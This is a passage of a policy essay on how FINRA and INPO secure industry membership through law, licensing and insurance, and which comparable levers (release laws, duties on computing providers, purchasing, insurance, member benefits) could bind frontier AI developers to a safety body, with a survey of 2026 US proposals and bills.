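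The SEC proposed closing the gap in 2015 and again in 2022, and adopted the change in 2023. The exempt firms had until 6 September 2024 to join FINRA or limit their trading to exchanges they belonged to. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-19* (2023) introduced a short application form for firms that had to join because of the change, and the law firm Katten told clients that these firms could skip the usual interview.

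Two narrow exemptions remain for exchange members without customer accounts. One covers orders that an exchange sends to another market to comply with rules protecting better prices there. The other covers the share part of a combined order for shares and options.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for certain exchange members* contained the narrower rule in October 2024, and the SEC does not appear to have reversed it since. In June 2026, however, the SEC proposed repealing the main price-protection rule for shares, according to Mealey's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Trade-Through Rule, Other Regulation NMS Provision* (2026). Repeal would remove part of the reason for the first exemption.

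### Foreign brokers and Rule 15a-6

SEC Rule 15a-6, adopted in 1989, lets foreign brokers serve large American institutions, such as banks and investment funds, without registering with the SEC or joining FINRA. The most important version of this arrangement requires a registered US broker to act as an intermediary.

The foreign broker can find the client and negotiate the terms of a trade. The US broker is responsible for carrying out the trade, sending the confirmation, keeping the records, meeting the capital requirements, and safeguarding the client's money and securities. It must also check that the foreign staff involved have no disqualifying record and get their consent to be served with US legal papers. The foreign broker must give the SEC documents and testimony on request, unless its own country's law prevents this.

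FINRA's rules therefore bind the US broker, which risks its membership if it does the job carelessly. FINRA cannot inspect or expel the foreign broker, which remains an outsider. The SEC presumably tolerates this because the clients are large institutions that can judge a broker for themselves. The arrangement is not available to ordinary savers, although a foreign broker can handle a trade that an American customer requests unprompted.

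### Brokers who leave FINRA and stay in finance

Section 15(b)(8) covers trading in securities, so a person who gives similar advice under another kind of licence can avoid it. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022) tested earlier researchers' assumption that people who left FINRA's register had left finance. They downloaded the records of 1.2 million people who had been FINRA brokers at some point between 2010 and 2020, and looked for them in the registers of investment advisers, insurance sellers and futures dealers. When they checked 150 matches by hand, 2% were wrong.

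Of the 395,887 people who left FINRA's register, 133,827 (34%) were still registered with another regulator. The table gives the share of each group with serious misconduct on record, meaning a dismissal after allegations of improper behaviour, a criminal or regulatory sanction, or a civil judgment for financial wrongdoing. Settlements with customers don't count.

| Group | People | Serious misconduct on record |
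|---|---|---|
| Latest registration was with FINRA | 1,069,125 | 4.63% |
| Left FINRA, still registered elsewhere | 133,827 | 7.81% |
| of whom investment advisers | 90,740 | 5.80% |
| of whom insurance sellers | 50,777 | 11.89% |
| of whom futures dealers | 1,347 | 13.44% |

Some people hold more than one registration, so the last three groups overlap. The insurance figure is the most troubling, because about 6,000 people with serious misconduct on their records had left FINRA and could still sell insurance. The rate among futures dealers is higher, but that group is tiny.

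In 2017, the brokerage industry barred a man for life after finding that he had produced false documents and traded excessively in customers' accounts. He denied the claims and appealed. He still had an insurance registration in North Carolina, and the firm he had founded grew to 85 advisers in 48 states.

The table doesn't show whether FINRA's rules drove people out, since brokers with bad records may leave because no brokerage firm will hire them. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) has better evidence. It estimates that rule proposals FINRA made in 2018 and 2019 to push high-risk brokers out of the industry caused thousands to leave. Most of those people stayed in financial services, and the paper puts the share now registered as insurance sellers at 98%.

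Many moved with little effort because they already had an insurance registration when they left FINRA. More than 40% of the advisers in the 2025 paper's data are registered with more than one regulator.

Honigsberg and colleagues argue against counting these moves to insurance as a success, which they might be if people who had misused clients' investments went on to sell car insurance. More than 90% of those who moved kept licences to sell annuities, contracts that pay an income and often hold retirement savings. Those with misconduct on their FINRA records also continued to have higher rates of misconduct in insurance.

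Insurers have helped keep the boundary between insurance and securities regulation where it is. In 2009 the SEC decided that indexed annuities, whose returns follow a stock index, should come under federal securities rules. The following year, the insurance industry persuaded Congress to exempt them. At state level, Honigsberg and colleagues found that 93 of the 1,240 legislators on committees overseeing insurance were registered insurance sellers. The remedies they discuss include a single database of advisers' records across all the regulators.

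The more common move is to investment advice, which looks less worrying because the misconduct rate there is only a little above that of FINRA's own brokers. Investment advisers have no SRO; the SEC or a state supervises them directly. InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026) reports that firms registered with the SEC as advisers managed $176.8 trillion in 2025. More than half of FINRA's brokers are also registered as advisers, and Sokobin reports that 3,545 of them gave up their broker registration in 2025 and kept their adviser registration.

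### Why compulsion held, and what expulsion costs

The duty to join has lasted partly because it applies to trading itself. An unregistered firm breaks the law each time it buys or sells shares for a customer, and it can hardly do so without another broker or an exchange seeing the trade. The SEC also controls the exemptions, so FINRA's members can't excuse a firm they favour. But the SEC was slow to use that control, taking 47 years to remove the 1976 exemption for trading firms.

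The timing also mattered. Congress forced the last 600 firms to join only after the NASD had been running for more than forty years. By then, most firms belonged and the holdouts were used to SEC inspections. Copying FINRA for AI today would mean compelling firms to join a body with no such record.

The main objection to compulsory membership is that expulsion ends a business. In 1973, when membership was still optional, the NASD expelled 61 firms, about 1.7% of its members. Those firms could in principle carry on under SECO, unless the SEC also revoked their registration. After 1983, expelled firms no longer had that option. A mistaken expulsion can now destroy a sound firm, and rivals who help run the body might be tempted to use expulsion against a competitor.

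The right of appeal is the main protection, but it can come too late. A broker that wins its appeal after a year without trading may have no customers left. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm by a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. But waiting for the SEC's review can also let a dishonest firm keep trading in the meantime.

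With milder penalties available, an industry body can reserve expulsion for the worst cases. In 1973 the NASD also suspended 49 firms and 69 individuals, and it barred 183 individuals, three times the number of firms it expelled. Barring the person responsible can remove the danger while the firm and its other staff carry on. A barred broker may still be able to sell annuities under a state insurance licence, so exclusion is less complete for individuals than the objection suggests, though a firm that only trades securities has no such fallback.

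## How licences and insurance brought every US nuclear operator into INPO

No US law requires the owner of a nuclear power plant to join INPO, yet every operator belongs. An operator that left would keep its licence, at least at first, whereas a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA loses the right to trade. But the operator would soon have to explain why it left to its insurer, and probably to its regulator.

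### The founding of INPO

One of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out why. The Kemeny Commission wanted the federal regulator to impose strict standards, but in its first recommendation it told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO. This account comes from *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011). The Oil Spill Commission studied INPO to learn whether oil companies could copy it.

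The utilities joined quickly. Membership was probably less demanding at first, since INPO took a few years to work out its inspection process. As of 2011, no licence holder had given up its membership.

At that time INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and three or four more on preparation and review. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other operators who came for that one inspection. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

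INPO tells operators one another's grades but doesn't publish them. At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

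Membership cost roughly $950,000 per reactor in 2010, when INPO had a budget of $99 million and the country had 104 reactors. Members got a good deal. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave the Oil Spill Commission. A typical US reactor produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none.

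INPO didn't cause all of this improvement, because the regulator's rules and years of practice also made the plants better. But recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, as an INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The money saved by avoiding one would cover a reactor's dues for ten years at the 2010 rate. A nuclear operator may well get back more than it spends on safety, while a firm in the ten-firm case got back only a fifth, so the operator has much less reason to free ride.

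### The operating licence

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor. The licence doesn't require INPO membership, but licensing produces a complete public list of operators, so INPO has always known whom it had to recruit. The NRC can also order any licensed plant to shut down.

INPO used this power indirectly at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but was still dissatisfied. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), INPO had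 taken its unheeded warnings to the company's board and to the NRC.

The Oil Spill Commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when the industry learned how much power INPO had. The case also shows the limits of that power, since it took more than three years and the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to. Ellis testified that INPO had persuaded other companies to shut plants down or delay starting them, but a company that refused could presumably have carried on until the NRC stepped in.

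INPO normally shows its assessments only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. But it meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and tells the regulator about any plant with serious problems. An operator that ignores INPO can therefore expect more attention from the NRC.

### Training

The NRC relies on INPO most openly for training. People who run a reactor's controls need their own NRC licences, and must normally describe their training and experience when they apply. They can leave out this description if the plant certifies that they completed an NRC-approved programme on a suitable simulator. INPO accredits the plants' training programmes, and INPO's *Member Services* advertises accredited training as a way to comply with NRC rules. The NRC scheduled its 2026 accreditation meeting with INPO for August, under an agreement the two signed in 2022.

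The NRC still makes its own checks. Both INPO and the NRC carried out inspections at the Palisades plant in Michigan before its training centre won accreditation, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*. An operator outside INPO could presumably satisfy the NRC another way, but it would have to build and defend its own training programme while every other plant used the standard one.

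Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to reduce NRC inspections. This reasoning is risky because utilities listen to INPO partly out of fear of the NRC, so a weaker NRC could leave INPO with less influence over a stubborn operator.

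### Property insurance and NEIL

The NRC requires every reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The insurance pays to stabilise and decontaminate the site after an accident, which a bankrupt owner might otherwise leave undone. Plant owners buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, so its policyholders are also its members.

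The best evidence of how NEIL treats INPO membership is its 2014 policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, which Clark (2015) sent to the NRC in *Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection*. The policy ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the operator's membership and NEIL doesn't hear about it within five business days. An operator that loses its membership but reports it promptly is still insured. However, another clause lets NEIL's board cancel the policy at any time with 60 days' notice, and it doesn't limit the board's reasons.

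The automatic clause applies when INPO suspends or cancels a membership, so it may not cover a utility that resigns. The Oil Spill Commission describes a broader condition, under which NEIL requires operators to be active INPO members, or else to report that they have left and show how they will arrange equivalent oversight. It adds that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any member that left INPO. Trout, who proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers, cites a 2022 dissertation for the stronger claim that NEIL's members must join INPO.

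The evidence for this broader condition is second-hand. The 2014 policy confirms that an operator must report the loss of its membership and that NEIL could then cancel the operator's cover. The policy does not flatly require operators to join, and the option of equivalent oversight comes from the commission's account. No operator had left by 2011, so NEIL's response to a departure was still untested.

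Suppose INPO expelled an operator today, and NEIL's terms were still those of 2014. Four things could follow.

1. The operator tells NEIL within five business days, or its policy ends.
2. NEIL's board decides whether to cancel, giving 60 days' notice.
3. If NEIL cancels, the operator has to find $1.06 billion of cover elsewhere or break NRC rules.
4. The NRC decides whether to shut the plant down.

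An operator would be reckless to risk a reactor to save about a million dollars a year in dues, even though NEIL's board or the NRC could be lenient and another insurer might offer cover at a high price.

Sites with better INPO grades also pay NEIL lower premiums. NEIL's staff visit INPO at least once a year to read the grades, though they can't take copies. The Oil Spill Commission calls the incentive to follow INPO's advice "tremendous", which may be too strong. The South Texas policy cost $4.785 million for the year, so a discount of a fifth would have saved about $1 million, roughly half of INPO's dues for two reactors at the 2010 rate. The plant had a second NEIL policy for larger losses, so the full discount could have been bigger. The threat of losing cover altogether must matter far more than the discount.

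NEIL relies partly on INPO but also has its own safety standards. If a plant breaks them, NEIL can raise the plant's premium or deductible, or suspend part of its cover. If NEIL discovers a dangerous condition, it can ask the plant to take the equipment out of service, and if the plant refuses, NEIL can suspend the cover on that equipment. It can also suspend cover when the NRC suspends a licence or orders a shutdown.

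NEIL's members have a direct reason to care about one another's plants, because NEIL can demand extra premiums from all of them after a year of heavy losses. For South Texas, the limit was ten times the annual premium, or $47.85 million. An operator that cancels its policy still owes its share of that year's losses.

### The retrospective premium under the Price-Anderson Act

NEIL covers damage to the plant itself. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with harm to the public, and makes the owners of large reactors pay for one another's accidents. The owners of each site buy $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers. If claims from an accident exceed that, the owner of every reactor in the scheme pays a share of the rest, called a retrospective premium because it is due after the accident.

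*§ 140.109 Appendix I* of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the standard policy, which requires an owner to pay when an accident happens at its own reactor or any other reactor in the scheme. The insurers divide the claims above the first layer among the reactors in proportion to their maximum premiums. The maximum is the same for all 95 participating reactors, so each reactor's share is 1/95.

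The NRC adjusts the maximum for inflation every five years, and the next change is due in 2028. Its current figures give these totals for a single accident.

| Source of money | Per reactor | 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum retrospective premium | $158.026 million | $15.012 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge | $7.901 million | $0.751 billion |
| Owners' total | $165.927 million | $15.763 billion |
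| First layer, from the site's own policy | | $0.500 billion |
| Total available | | $16.263 billion |

If claims went beyond $16.263 billion, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of claims. The first layer of insurance pays $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. In the worst case it would owe $1.66 billion. It therefore has good reason to want inspectors in other companies' plants.

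Sharing the claims this way gives a careless owner little reason to be careful. If the accident happens at its only reactor, it pays $47 million, the same as for any other reactor, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay about 99% of the claims above the first layer. A careful owner gets no reduction in its share. The careless owner would also lose its plant, which is a stronger deterrent, but NEIL would cover much of the damage. The industry still needs INPO to find careless owners and press them to change.

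Avoiding the retrospective premium probably wasn't enough by itself to justify INPO's cost. At the 2010 rate for dues and today's maximum premium, INPO would have to cut the annual chance of a worst-case accident somewhere in the country by about 0.6 percentage points for its members' expected savings on premiums to cover their dues. Members had more to fear from how the public and the government would respond to an accident.

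The utilities did not found a safety body in response to retrospective premiums, which began in August 1977, about a year and a half before Three Mile Island. The premiums they could have owed were much smaller then. The accident did not trigger them, because insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the first layer of insurance was $140 million at the time. The utilities founded INPO only in response to the accident and the threat of much stricter regulation.

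### Rees's argument in Hostages of Each Other

The best-known explanation of INPO's success comes from Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. The accident convinced the utilities that the public would judge the whole industry by its worst plant, so every company's future depended on its least competent peer. Rees argues that the utilities organised themselves against this shared threat. Their executives put pressure on laggards through INPO, and the prospect of government action gave that pressure force.

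This explains why utilities would want INPO to be strict, but it can't be the whole explanation. Chemical companies could also be hurt by each other's accidents, yet Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner. Nuclear operators had several advantages over chemical companies.

There were far fewer nuclear utilities than members of Responsible Care, which had about 160. Chief executives from 26 utilities could sit in one room and hear about every plant. Peer pressure works better when the person who has to explain a bad grade knows everyone listening.

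Nuclear plants also stay in one place, so inspectors can return every two years and check whether managers fixed what they promised to. Responsible Care's members originally assessed themselves, so they could report progress that nobody had checked.

Competition was also weaker. Many utilities recover their costs through electricity rates that a public authority sets, so a company that spends more on safety doesn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. But weak competition may not be essential. A subsidiary of NRG, which sells power in Texas's competitive market, owned 44% of the South Texas Project when NEIL wrote the 2014 policy, and the plant was still a member of INPO. Competition may do more harm while a safety body is forming than after everyone has joined.

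The last advantage was the NRC, which could close a plant that ignored its peers. All four were present in the same industry, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the Peach Bottom case suggests that the regulator mattered a great deal.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and questions whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily judge these criticisms because INPO's grades are confidential. The grades do at least agree with other assessments. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that the surcharges American Nuclear Insurers sets after its own inspections correlate with an INPO safety index and with NRC reports.

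Dozens of new companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, and they are now testing Rees's argument. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors.

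Most of the companies hoping to build reactors have never built one, and many designs exist only on paper. These firms would suffer if one of them had an accident, so by Rees's reasoning they should want INPO's help. Morris thinks they see it as more red tape because they haven't experienced its benefits.

Their reluctance hasn't yet ended INPO's record of having every US operator as a member, because the supplier programme is separate from an operator's membership. INPO had 11 suppliers in the programme, confidentiality agreements with another seven and early talks with five more. Insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so the startups may join once they need insurance. But the duty to pay retrospective premiums, one of the older pressures to join, may not apply to them, because it covers only reactors of 100 megawatts or more and some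 of the new designs are much smaller.

### Whether offshore drilling could copy INPO

The oil industry faced a similar problem but was less suited to INPO's approach. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Oil Spill Commission concluded that oil companies should create a safety institute based on INPO's principles, alongside stronger government regulation, but warned against copying INPO wholesale.

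The commission saw good reasons to think such a body could work. Oil companies could easily afford it, and the spill had shown that one company's accident could threaten the whole industry. They also need the government's permission to drill, as nuclear operators need a licence. The government has more control over offshore drilling than over nuclear power, because it manages the seabed and sets the terms of the leases. It could require companies to take part in the safety institute to get access to the oil.

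The two industries differed mostly in how they worked. Offshore operators ranged from global oil companies to small independents. Exploration rigs moved from place to place and drilled through different rock each year, whereas nuclear plants used a few known designs. Oil companies worried that inspectors from rival firms would see their trade secrets, and that cooperating on safety would expose them to antitrust claims. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* made the same points and added that antitrust law is less of a problem for regulated utilities.

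Fragmentation may be a weaker objection than it looks. The commission noted, citing Rees, that the nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island. The utilities became more cohesive after the accident, so a designer need not wait for a cohesive industry before starting a safety body.

Contractors were a harder problem. BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed nine of the people who died. Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. A body that bound only the oil companies would not have covered these firms, whose mistakes contributed to the disaster. The commission therefore wanted members to require their contractors to follow the same safety rules.

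It also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power.

Offshore drilling had nothing close to the shared liability that connects nuclear operators. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, though the cap didn't apply to clean-up costs or to cases such as gross negligence. When Congress considered a much higher cap, smaller companies objected that they couldn't afford the insurance, and the effort stalled.

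Without that financial link, some members of the commission doubted that companies would join voluntarily. They thought the government might have to require membership before a firm could drill in areas that regulators considered risky (Insurance Journal, 2010). Such a requirement would have resembled the legal duty that binds brokers to FINRA more than the mixture of insurance, reputation and fear of the NRC that keeps nuclear operators in INPO.

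## Choosing what AI developers would lose by staying out

An AI developer in the United States needs no licence to release a model and shares no insurer with its rivals, so an AI safety body would lack the pressures that keep nuclear operators in INPO. Unlike brokers, who must join FINRA, AI developers have no statutory duty to join a safety body. The body's designers can choose from five substitutes: a law against releasing unapproved models, duties on the companies that supply computing power, government purchasing rules, insurance, and members-only benefits.

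In the ten-firm case, a condition had to make an outsider lose more than 0.8 a year, or more than 2.6 if outsiders could also take members' customers. AI labs compete hard on release dates, so the higher figure is probably the better guide. The table gives rough judgements of how much pressure each condition would put on each kind of outsider.

| Condition | Large US lab that refuses or leaves | US startup | Open-weights developer | Foreign lab |
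|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law against unapproved models | strong | strong, if the law covers it | strong on the official release, weak on copies | strong on sales to US businesses |
| Duties on computing providers | strong, if the law covers its own data centres | strong | strong on hosted copies only | strong on US servers only |
| Government purchasing | moderate | weak | weak, except through contractors | weak |
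| Insurance that firms can decline | weak | very weak | very weak | very weak |
| Benefits for members | moderate | weak | weak | very weak |

### A law against releasing unapproved models

Congress could make it illegal to release a frontier model in the United States until a safety body or an agency has approved it. This would be the closest equivalent to the law that stops brokers from trading without joining FINRA. A lab that sells to the public could hardly hide a breach, because its customers would be using the model.

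Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes two stages. At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

During the first stage, a lab that refuses to join loses little except the prestige that Hassabis expects frontier status to carry. It might still join early to help design tests that it will have to pass in the second stage, but only if it believes that stage is coming. For brokers, NASD membership became compulsory only 44 years after the body was founded. The plan also doesn't specify who decides whether the tests work. If the members decide, any lab that prefers voluntary testing can keep finding faults in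 the tests.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Any company that has developed a frontier model would become a member, and a federal agency would oversee the organisation. Before releasing a substantially new model, a lab would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check compliance once a year and report to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common technical standards would come later.

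A lab could therefore satisfy the first audits by writing an undemanding framework and following it, much as a chemical company could meet Responsible Care's waste rules by saving office paper. Google lists what a framework must contain, including risk thresholds, security for model weights and incident response plans, but each lab decides how strict to be until common standards exist.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a Trump administration proposal for an independent regulator, similar to FINRA, that would report to the SEC. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The White House later left it to the labs to act first, so the Bessent plan was presumably dormant by late September.

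Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls enforcement the least developed part of these proposals and sets out a procedure for it. A statute would bind every frontier developer to the body's rules, and disputes would go through five steps.

1. Examiners, who are separate from the staff who design the tests, audit a lab's choice of data, its training and its monitoring after release.
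2. If they find a possible violation and the lab disputes it, the two sides try to agree on a remedy.
3. If they can't agree, the body holds a formal hearing.
4. The lab can appeal to the body's board and then to the supervising agency.
5. After that it can go to a federal court.

The body would impose the lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the agency. The agency could also enforce the rules itself, which gives the body a reason to act first. Thomas adds that the law favors this arrangement, because courts don't let a private body make binding rules without government approval.

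The easiest way for a lab to avoid a release law is to keep its model for internal use. Hassabis's second stage covers models that a lab deploys in the US market, so a lab could use an untested model internally for as long as it liked. Thomas closes this gap by requiring models for internal use to pass the tests too. A lab could also release a long series of small updates, none large enough to need a new review, so the law has to define when a changed model counts as a new one.

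Testers also need a right to access the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a lab now grants access when it chooses, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. They would put model access and several years of funding into the same agreement, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either.

### Whether a government agency should set the rules instead

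Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. If an agency writes the rules for everyone, no lab can escape them by refusing to join an industry body. Outsiders might also accept an agency more readily, because they would not have to fund and obey an organisation that their rivals helped to run.

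OpenAI also prefers an agency, but a weaker one. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to go through an evaluation at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could still release a model that did badly. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance because it was understaffed, the developer could release the model without penalty.

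The case for government control is partly about trust. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies.

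*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) shows what stricter government control might involve. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. Examiners would work inside the companies, where they would have a better chance of noticing a dangerous model that never goes on sale.

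Industry funding creates another problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the firms whose securities they rated, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the process of deciding what counts as safe.

Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an agency everything an industry body would have. He doubts that it would, because a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and Congress does not pass laws that pay civil servants that much. He also argues that agencies have lost their independence, since the president can now remove their leaders at will. The industry body's board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Most of them would come from outside the industry.

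His worry about independence has some support. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. But Thomas's design would limit political control without removing it, because he would build his supervising agency around the same centre, and that agency could veto board candidates and write a rule itself if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one.

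A company that supports regulation in principle may not support it in detail. Amodei had described an aviation-style regulator, but the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, was far from that. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the main House bill and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that it would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

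### What Congress and the White House had done by December 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to certain models 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement and gives the government no power to stop a release.

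That same month, the government found other ways to apply pressure. It used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. The government later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A lab that refuses to cooperate therefore risks losing its product, but it can't know in advance what would trigger that loss.

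Congress has several bills that would put clearer powers into law.

| Measure | What a developer would face | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), original version | audits, incident reports and risk assessments | introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | evaluations, and a regulator able to block dangerous models | published in November |
| SAFE AI Act | the same, with civil penalties and emergency powers | outline 19 November, then a discussion draft |
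| MONITOR Act | no release of an advanced model without approval | introduced in the Senate |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. The bill would set duties that vary with the size of the developer and replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

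The revised version comes from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had cosponsored the original. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

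The SAFE AI Act is unrelated to SAFA, the labs' planned standards authority, or to the Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE guidelines. Sara Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). With a Commerce Department regulator in charge, SAFA would probably matter only if the regulator chose to rely on its standards or auditors.

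Senators were working on a separate draft bill in September. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

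None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again.

Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which the signatories of the September accord had promised to do. The deadline will be an early test of whether informal pressure is enough.

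### Duties and levies on computing providers

Training and running frontier models takes large data centres, which relatively few companies own. A law could forbid these companies from serving a developer that has not met the safety body's rules. The body would then have far fewer firms to watch, and a cloud company with thousands of other customers would have little reason to risk a penalty to keep one developer.

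This condition can reach outsiders who never deal with the body. Thomas would bar cloud hosts, resellers and deployers from offering a foreign company's closed model unless the body had certified its US version. He would apply a similar rule to open-weights models. These rules would need an act of Congress, and they would work much better on businesses than on individuals, who can find a foreign service or run a small model at home.

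A developer could evade the duty by training abroad, buying its own chips or splitting a training run among several cloud providers. The law would need to cover developers' own data centres and make cloud providers share enough information to spot a split run. A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer rents, but it may not know what the customer is training.

Another difficulty is that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop AI models. A duty to inspect customers would give them a reason to ask rivals about their plans, and an excuse to refuse them service. The safety body or an agency could avoid this by deciding itself whether a provider may serve a customer, and telling the provider only the decision.

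Thomas also wants computing providers to fund the body. They would pay a percentage of spending on computing power, within upper and lower limits set by Congress, and pass the cost on to their customers. Outsiders who use American data centres, including foreign labs, would therefore help pay for the safety work. No single developer could threaten the body by withholding its dues.

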